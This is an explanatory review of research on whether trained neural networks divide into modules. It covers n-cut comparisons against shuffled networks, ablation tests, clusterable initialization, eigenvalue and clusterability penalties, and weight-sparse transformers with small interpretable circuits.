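Each of the 40 classifiers with four hidden layers and no L1 or L2 regularization had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles. This holds for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with and without dropout, before and after pruning. Even so, the best average for MNIST leaves 70% of the weight crossing between groups. If the groups are of similar size, about 150 neurons each, that corresponds to a Rent exponent of 0.93. For a group containing a twelfth of IBM01, an exponent between 0.45 and 0.50 predicts that the number of nets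 leaving the group is only 2% to 3% of its number of pins. The circuit percentage is based on counts of nets and the neural network percentage on magnitudes of weights, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Most of the small convolutional networks did no better than their shuffles. Only 13 of 80 beat all 50 shuffles, and ten of those 13 had L2 regularization and no pruning. So the classifier's result does not extend to image classifiers in general, even on the same images.

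### Training on random labels

Perhaps training lowers the n-cut automatically, whatever the network learns. To find out, Filan and colleagues trained the same architecture on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks couldn't memorize the labels and stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. With 3,000 images and longer training, the networks without dropout memorized all of them. The table gives results after pruning:

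| Training data | Dropout | Training accuracy | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 random images | no | 10% | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 random images | yes | 10% | 9.31 | 9.32 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 random images | no | 100% | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000 random images | yes | 21% | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |
| MNIST | no | 100% | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |

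Training on the 60,000 images for 1,000 passes instead of 20 did not change the result. To lower the n-cut relative to the shuffles, training must therefore fit the network to its data, not just update the weights.

However, the networks that memorized noise had a larger gap than those that learned to read digits, 4.5% compared with 3.3%. Memorizing random labels involves no sub-tasks, such as detecting a stroke or a loop, that a group of neurons could perform. An n-cut below the shuffles therefore can't show that the groups perform recognizable sub-tasks. The training schedules differed, so the sizes of the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but this conclusion depends only on memorization producing a gap at all.

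The experiment also rules out the uninteresting explanation that a trained network differs from its shuffles only because it ignores the pixels near the border, which are almost always black in MNIST. Random images have no such pixels. The experiment doesn't address the earlier concern that some neurons have much heavier connections than others.

Dropout seems to lower n-cuts largely by affecting which connections survive pruning. In networks trained with dropout, shuffling only the nonzero weights, as described earlier, gave much lower n-cuts than ordinary shuffling.

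### Tasks with a known division

An experimenter can also choose a task whose parts are known in advance, which comes close to supplying an answer key. Filan and colleagues placed two narrowed MNIST digits side by side in one image. In one version the digits are different and the label is their sum, keeping only the last digit, so 7 and 8 give 5. A network could use some neurons for the left digit and others for the right, and combine the results near the end. In the control version, both halves show the same digit and the label is that digit, so the network has less need to process them separately. They built the same pair of tasks from Fashion-MNIST. These are the averages after pruning:

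| Task | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Gap | Below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same digit | 8.92 | 9.04 | 1.3% | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST, different digits | 8.46 | 9.18 | 7.9% | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, same class | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4.0% | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, different classes | 8.64 | 9.05 | 4.5% | 5 of 5 |

The MNIST result fits the prediction. The Fashion-MNIST gaps are nearly equal, and the n-cut itself is higher for different classes than for the same class.

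With 12 groups, the n-cut is a poor measure for this question. If a network consisted of two completely separate halves, with evenly spread weights inside each half, six equal groups in each half would give an n-cut of 10, compared with 11 for a network with no structure. Complete separation would thus lower the score by only 9%. A gap of 7.9% is compatible with a strong division into two, but also with many weaker patterns unrelated to left and right.

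To test the groups directly, an analyst can split the network into two groups, using one of the earlier methods to rule out between-layer cuts. Each input neuron corresponds to a pixel in the left or right half of the image, so the analyst can use the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the input neurons' groups match the two halves. For hidden neurons, the analyst can blank out one half of the image and record which activations change.

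The small convolutional networks gave weaker results. A convolutional channel detects the same feature everywhere in an image, so Filan and colleagues put the two pictures in separate color channels instead of side by side. Four of the 40 networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. All four were trained without pruning on images with different classes in the two channels.

Another failed prediction came from Filan and colleagues' initial suspicion that modules arise because different parts of a network handle different kinds of input. They mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, where the label is the number of lines. If different neurons handled digits and lines, the n-cut for the mixture should have been lower than for either dataset alone. Without dropout, it fell between the two: 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines, and 7.96 or 8.26 for mixtures, depending on whether both kinds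 of image appeared in every class. They caution that the line images are artificial. They also report no shuffles for the mixtures, so differences in the sizes of the weights could have affected the scores.

### Removing groups of neurons

None of these scores measures what a group does. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested groups by intervening on the networks. They clustered each network into 16 groups, or 32 for ImageNet networks, and split each group by layer. For every resulting set of neurons, they drew 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer and took four measurements on all 20 sets:

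- Overall damage. They set all weights into and out of the set to zero and recorded how much test accuracy fell. A set whose removal causes a large drop is important.
- Damage by class. They subtracted the smallest drop for any class from the largest. A set that serves only one class should give a large difference.
- Joint activation. They optimized an input image to activate the whole set as strongly as possible. If one image can activate all the neurons strongly, they probably respond to related features.
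- Output certainty. They fed that image to the network and measured how strongly the output favored one class.

They summarized the comparisons with a Fisher statistic and an effect measure. For the Fisher statistic, each set's rank among the 20 becomes a fraction p, from 0.025 if it ranks ahead of all 19 random sets to 0.975 if it ranks behind them all. The statistic is the average of −ln p over a network's sets. It is 0.98 if the clustering does no better than chance, and can be at most 3.69. The effect measure is the average of 2x / (x + μ) over the sets, where x is a set's measurement and μ is the average for its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means that the measurement is about 10% higher than for random sets.

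Hod and colleagues built their graphs either from weights or from correlations between activations, and clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. These are the results for weight-based clustering of whole networks:

| Network | Overall damage, Fisher | Overall damage, effect | Damage by class, effect | Joint activation, Fisher | Joint activation, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
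| Four hidden layers, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

A Fisher statistic of 2.13 would result if 42% of the sets beat all their random counterparts and the rest ranked as chance would predict. Hod and colleagues tested overall damage in 20 combinations of five networks and four clustering methods. The Fisher statistic was above 0.98 in all 20, but the effect measure was above 1 in only seven. The clustering therefore finds more highly important sets than chance would, although a typical set is often less important than a random one. Filan similarly concludes in his thesis that some, but not all, of the groups are important and coherent.

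The sets don't specialize in particular classes. For damage by class, the effect measure was below 1 in all 20 combinations, so removing a random set usually harmed the classes more unevenly than removing one of these sets. Output certainty gave significant results in almost no combinations. On joint activation, the sets did better than random sets in 16 of 20 combinations, but mostly by small amounts. The exceptions were the activation-based groups in VGG on CIFAR-10, which scored roughly twice as high as random sets.

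### What the random groups don't control for

The random sets match the real ones in size and layer but not in total connection weight, and this difference could matter a lot.

Suppose clustering merely separates neurons with heavy connections from neurons with negligible ones, so that half of the sets contain all the neurons that noticeably affect the output. Removing a heavy set would then do more damage than removing any of its random counterparts, and removing a light set would do less. The Fisher statistic would be (3.69 + 0.03) / 2 ≈ 1.86, well above chance, because it responds much more to low values of p than to high ones. If removing a heavy set did twice the average damage and removing a light one did none, the effect measure would be (1.33 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.67. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the Fisher statistic is 1.50 and the effect measure is 0.68.

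This doesn't prove that the VGG groups formed that way. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of very high and very low ranks can raise the statistic, and they count such a mixture as a positive result because the clustering still found some unusual sets. But finding important neurons is a weaker result than finding neurons that work together. Comparing the real sets with random sets of the same total weight would help distinguish the two.

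Removal also doesn't test whether groups work separately. Two groups may both be essential because each depends on the other's output at every step. The paired-digit task offers a better test. An analyst could remove the neurons that seem to process the left digit, then train a simple classifier to read each digit from the last hidden layer. If the groups are separate, only the left digit should become hard to read, and removing the other group instead should affect only the right digit.

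Hod and colleagues describe their measures as a way to screen for groups worth studying further. The measures don't identify a group's sub-task or how groups relate to each other. All the networks in the table are image classifiers, so similar tests on language models could give different results, particularly since residual connections change the graph so much.

### What a low cut implies about function

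A low enough cut does limit how much groups can influence each other. In the 2-3-2 network, 14% of the edge weight leaves the average group. Suppose the hidden neurons are ReLUs without biases, and someone deletes all six connections between the two groups:

| x1, x2 | y1 and y2, whole network | y1 and y2, connections between groups deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.67 and 1.16 | 0.63 and 1.20 |
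| −1, 1 | −0.51 and 1.18 | −0.48 and 1.20 |
| 1, 0 | 0.64 and −0.06 | 0.63 and 0.00 |

The outputs barely change, so someone can study each group separately with only a small error. But in the classifier, an average of 70% of a group's weight is on connections to other groups, so deleting those connections would remove most of the network.

The same deletion works as a test on any network. An analyst deletes every connection between the recovered groups and measures accuracy, then repeats this with random groups that have the same number of neurons in each layer. Ideally, the connections deleted between the random groups also have about the same total weight as those deleted between the recovered groups. If the network keeps much more of its accuracy with the recovered groups, they are more independent than one would predict from their weights alone. Further training after the deletion would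 weaken the test, because it could reorganize the network to fit the groups.

Even if the groups are independent, we still don't know what each one computes. Karadağ and colleagues describe how hardware reverse engineers find out by comparing a recovered group's structure with a library of known components. If the group looks like a multiplier, for example, they can use a formal solver to check whether it gives the right answer for every possible input.

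Neural networks have no comparable library, and a trained group of neurons usually approximates a function instead of computing it exactly. An analyst can still state a hypothesis about a group precisely enough to test it. For instance, if a group seems to measure the slant of a digit, the analyst can replace its outputs with values calculated from the slant alone and check whether the network remains accurate.

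## Make the network sparser or more modular by training

In an ordinary trained classifier, most of the weight is between groups of neurons, so even a well-chosen partitioner can find little modular structure. Some researchers have instead changed how they train the network to produce more of the structure a partitioner relies on, either by encouraging groups of strongly connected neurons or by removing nearly all the connections.

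### Give random groups a head start

Filan and colleagues tried changing only the starting weights. They initialize the network as usual and give each hidden neuron one of c tags at random. They multiply the weight between two neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and the weight between two neurons with the same tag by

1 + (1 − β)(c − 1)

This keeps the average magnitude of the weights the same. Training then proceeds as normal, with nothing to hold the groups together.

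For the classifier with four hidden layers, they used ten tags and β = 0.6. Weights between neurons with the same tag start 4.6 times as large as usual, so 46% of the weight between hidden layers starts inside the groups instead of 10%. The table shows the average n-cuts after training:

| Dataset | Pruned | Ordinary start | Clusterable start | Shuffles of the clusterable networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
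| MNIST | no | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 |
| MNIST | yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 9.88 | 8.75 | 10.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 |

On MNIST with pruning, the share of weight leaving the average group falls from 74% to 48%, while test accuracy drops only from 98.4% to 98.3%. Shuffled versions of these networks score about the same as shuffled ordinary networks, so the improvement comes from the arrangement of the weights, not their sizes.

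Pruning probably helps because it tends to keep the strengthened connections. Pairs of neurons with the same tag make up a tenth of the possible connections between hidden layers, and pruning keeps a tenth of the weights. If the starting weights are normally distributed, pruning them directly would mean that nearly four fifths of the surviving weights between hidden layers joined neurons with the same tag.

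The method had little effect on convolutional networks. In the small one, clusterable initialization lowered the pruned n-cut on MNIST from 10.46 to 10.15, but the n-cut of the shuffles was still lower, at 10.00. None of the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Filan and colleagues used a weaker setting for these networks, β = 0.8, so only 28% of the weight started inside the groups. This may explain part of the difference.

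Clusterable initialization restores the assumption that modules are denser inside than outside. The tags also serve as something like a designer's list of modules, which an analyst can compare with the recovered groups. But the tags are random, so a perfect match would show only that training kept the groups, not that it gave them different functions.

### Why a small eigenvalue means a cheap cut

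Filan and colleagues also tried encouraging modularity throughout training by penalizing the small eigenvalues used in spectral clustering. We saw earlier that the second eigenvalue λ is a lower limit on the n-cut of any division into two groups. Penalizing λ makes sense only if a small λ also guarantees that some division has a low n-cut.

Spectral clustering gives each neuron i a number uᵢ. With dᵢ for the neuron's degree and Aᵢⱼ for the weight of an edge, the eigenvalue is

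λ = sum over edges of Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² / sum over neurons of dᵢuᵢ²

The numbers, weighted by degree, must add up to 0, so the neurons can't all have the same nonzero number. If λ is 0, every edge joins two neurons with equal numbers. Since the numbers aren't all equal, the graph must consist of separate pieces with no edges between them.

If λ is small but not 0, we can line up the neurons by their numbers and cut the line at some point. Heavy edges mostly join neurons that are close together, so most cutting points sever little weight. The neurons are spread out, so many of these points leave substantial volume on both sides. By the Cheeger inequality, the share of the smaller side's volume that leaves it is at most √(2λ) at the best cutting point. For an eigenvalue of 0.005, for example, this share is at most 10%.

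The guarantee is often loose. In the 2-3-2 network, λ is 0.263, which guarantees only that the share is at most 73%, while the actual share is 15%. Filan and colleagues cite an extension in which a small kth eigenvalue guarantees a good division into k groups.

Training also needs to know how each weight affects the eigenvalue. If we scale the numbers so that the denominator is 1, increasing the weight of an edge by a small amount changes λ by that amount times

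(uᵢ − uⱼ)² − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)

In the 2-3-2 network, adding 0.01 to the connection between x1 and h3, which are in different groups, raises λ by about 0.0034. Adding 0.01 to the connection between x1 and h1, which are in the same group, lowers λ by about 0.0003. The penalty therefore weakens connections between groups and strengthens those within groups.

### What the eigenvalue penalty achieved

Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on a smaller classifier, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Computing eigenvalues had seemed too expensive for larger networks, though they later found that a coding problem had caused most of the expense. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and trained ten networks in each condition:

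| Penalty | Pruned | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

With pruning, the penalty lowers the n-cut by 1.60 in the trained networks and by 1.12 in the shuffled ones. Most of the drop therefore comes from changes in the sizes of the weights, which shuffling preserves. Without pruning, the shuffled networks have a lower n-cut than the trained ones. L1 regularization had a similar effect, and tiny groups in the shuffled networks could again be the reason.

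The gap between trained and shuffled networks grows with the penalty, from 4% to 13% in pruned networks. The error rate of the pruned networks also rises, from 6.6% to 10.4%, an increase of more than half, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. Clusterable initialization gave a larger gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but on a different network.

The penalty also doesn't specify which kind of cut should get a lower weight. A layered network already has a low second eigenvalue because of its depth, and training could lower it further by weakening one whole layer of connections. Normalizing each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a norm of √2, as described earlier, doesn't fully prevent this, because their total magnitude can still fall as they become sparser. A neuron with 64 equal incoming weights would have a total of 11.3, while one with a single nonzero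 weight would have 1.4. Counting each group's neurons by layer would show whether training had weakened a whole layer.

### Choose the groups before training

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, decide which neurons belong together before training begins. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into groups and measure clusterability by

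C = sum of w² over connections inside groups / sum of w² over all connections

With k equal groups, C is about 1/k for random weights and 1 for completely separate groups. In the 2-3-2 network, C is 0.98 for the first matrix and 0.97 for the second. If the weights were not squared, the share inside the groups would be only 87%.

They first applied spectral clustering to individual weight matrices in ordinary trained networks. Even with two groups, C reached only about 0.6 on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.5 for random groups. They call such groups highly enmeshed. This agrees with the results for the classifiers in the previous section. Depth can't explain the enmeshment here, because each graph contains only one matrix.

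To separate the groups, they train the network to minimize

loss = cross-entropy − λ · (sum of C over the chosen matrices)

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of prediction error, and λ is now a constant that sets how much clusterability counts. Most experiments used λ = 40 and four equal-sized groups of neighboring neurons. Starting from groups recovered by clustering gave no lasting advantage over these arbitrary ones.

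With λ = 40, raising C from 0.25 to 1 in a single matrix lowers the loss by 30. A ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the loss rewards separating the groups much more than predicting correctly. The network therefore has to learn the task with the separation more or less imposed, although Golechha and colleagues report that their results were stable for other values of λ.

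They applied this to fully connected networks on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. The transformer solved its task with every component fully clustered. They also fine-tuned three language models: GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and Gemma on chemistry questions.

### Smaller circuits without more specialization

In this field, a circuit is the part of a neural network that is enough to perform one task, such as recognizing ships. Golechha and colleagues found smaller circuits in the clustered CIFAR-10 networks. An earlier version of the paper, *Modular Training of Neural Networks*, reports that the circuits for the ten classes had between 33% and 90% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one, averaging 61%. On MNIST the average was about 38%.

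Part of this difference may be automatic. With four fully separated groups, three quarters of the entries in a weight matrix are zero, so a circuit that uses the matrix has fewer weights to include. Counting neurons as well as weights would help show whether the computation itself is simpler.

The groups didn't become more specialized. Golechha and colleagues switched off one group at a time, and also all groups but one. On CIFAR-10, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but groups in ordinary networks also specialized in classes. In Gemma, the groups hardly specialized in any category of chemistry problem, with or without the clusterability loss. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a group could seldom predict correctly alone.

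The earlier version reported that about 30% of samples needed all four groups in an ordinary model, compared with about 1% in a clustered one. But according to the revised abstract, the clustered models do not show more task specialization. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), a still earlier paper, used a similar penalty. Golechha has since withdrawn the paper.

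This method gives the analyst exact module boundaries, as a designer's file does for a circuit, so no partitioner is needed. But a circuit designer also chooses what each module does, whereas the groups here are arbitrary sets of neurons and the loss only rewards keeping them separate.

### Penalize long connections

Most wires in a circuit are short because designers place connected gates close together, but the neurons of an ordinary network have no positions. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing* that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the training loss nor the most popular regularization penalties.

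Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position and penalizes long connections more than short ones. During training, it also periodically swaps neurons within a layer to shorten the connections. They report modular networks on many simple tasks, such as computing symbolic formulas. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make decisions from rewards, and extracts modules from the trained networks.

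This gives the network short wires, which are one of the two explanations for low Rent exponents, but it does not create a design hierarchy. As with the grid, a small cut would not be evidence of modules, so the stability of the groups matters more than the size of the cut.

### Train with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) impose sparsity directly while training small language models on Python code. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix, and they lower it gradually, starting from a dense network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, compared with one in ten in the pruned classifier.

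They measured circuits on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the error below a target when every other node is held at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where the model reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. On average, circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with similar prediction error on ordinary code.

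One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing the circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance, so the rest of the network can't easily compensate for their loss.

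These circuits still have connections to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues count them for three circuits that they chose because they looked simple:

| Task | Neurons and channels | Edges to the rest of the network | Edges per neuron or channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

A cell in IBM01 has about four pins. The string circuit is roughly as sparse, but the bracket circuit is closer to the pruned classifier, which has 44 connections per neuron. The bracket circuit's count also leaves out 59 neurons and channels with 1,217 edges.

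Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. With a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

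Two papers build on this work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a person can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, unlike in a dense model. Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weights of an already trained model as products of sparse matrices and also finds smaller circuits. This avoids training a sparse model from scratch.

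Zhang also cites Jacob Drori's warning that a circuit found by search may follow rules that the full model doesn't use. The circuit can also benefit from the model's normalization steps, which amplify the remaining activations when the search removes others.

### Has anyone partitioned such a network?

Gao and colleagues look for circuits one task at a time instead of dividing the whole network into groups. Task circuits can overlap and need not cover every neuron, so they don't form a partition. A published partition of a weight-sparse language model is hard to find. Zhang's work is the closest, but it uses vision transformers that were trained dense and then pruned.

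Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier called DeiT-III, then trained it further to recover accuracy. For each block of neurons, Zhang built a graph of the block's inputs, hidden neurons and outputs, ran spectral clustering, and subtracted the n-cut from the average n-cut of shuffled copies. The table compares this gap with the size of the circuits behind 100 image classes:

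| Model | Gap in n-cut | Nodes in an average class circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 15.8% |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 15.8% |

The weights became more modular, but the circuits didn't get smaller, except that pruning weights throughout the network cut the circuits' weight counts to about a third and a ninth of the original. Relative to their size, the circuits for different classes shared as many nodes as before. At 90%, the model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to about 62%, and the circuits were still no simpler.

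Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organize a computation around those weights, while pruning after dense training only removes weights from a computation that is already organized. This could explain why Zhang's results differ from Gao and colleagues' results, but the two studies also differ in architecture, task and degree of sparsity. Zhang proposes testing the explanation by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

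Gao and colleagues have released their models, so others could try to partition them. Hyperedges might work here, because many neurons should each feed few nodes. The entries of the running vector would need special treatment, since many nodes can write to the same entry, while a net in a circuit normally has one driver. The comparison graphs should have the same number of connections at each node as the original. With ten equal connections per node, the earlier limit for cuts that arise by chance falls to about 24%, so even a random network might have a partition that cuts fairly few connections.

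### What sparsity leaves unrepaired

A sparse network still has signed weights. In the string circuit, a sign distinguishes the two kinds of quotation mark, and a graph of absolute weights loses that distinction. But cancellation is easier to find in a sparse network. The string circuit has nine edges, so an analyst can follow every path by hand and see whether two of them cancel.

Sparsity helps with the problem of weight scale if the analyst considers only which weights are nonzero, because rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change that. But the choice of which weights to keep can still depend on scale, and so can any score that uses their values, including Golechha and colleagues' measure C.

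The trained network also still has layers, so it still has low-weight cuts between them. Golechha et al. and Zhang avoid these cuts by clustering one matrix or one block at a time, but then the groups aren't connected across the network. For the clusterability loss, the solution is to use the same groups on both sides of each layer, so that a module continues from one matrix to the next.

The size of the modules is also still unknown. The groups of about 26 neurons in every hidden layer result from the choice of ten tags, and Golechha and colleagues call their own choice of four groups arbitrary. Equal groups could split a large module, as a strict balance limit could. Good accuracy wouldn't rule this out, because a network can often learn a task despite an awkward division.

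### Do imposed groups tell us about ordinary networks?

With clusterable initialization, a network can classify digits just as well with far less weight between its groups. These networks ended with an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks that had an ordinary start and the same training. The difference therefore comes from the starting weights rather than the task, and the result doesn't show that ordinary networks are organized this way.

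A modular network may still use the same algorithm as an ordinary one. In the earlier version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues report that the input weights of the clustered transformer for modular addition had nearly the same pattern of frequencies as previous researchers had found in an ordinary transformer. They take this as a sign that both networks learned the same algorithm.

Gao and colleagues have similar evidence from the bracket task. Their sparse model estimates nesting depth by averaging over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This suggests a shared weakness, though different mechanisms could produce the same error.

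Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, called bridges, to translate activations between them. When they changed the entry for quotation type in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They describe these results as preliminary. The training had also rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one.

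Even a perfect bridge would not partition the dense model. A bridge can map one node of the sparse model to a combination of many dense neurons, and the same neuron can contribute to several nodes. Two separate groups in the sparse model could therefore use the same neurons in the dense one.
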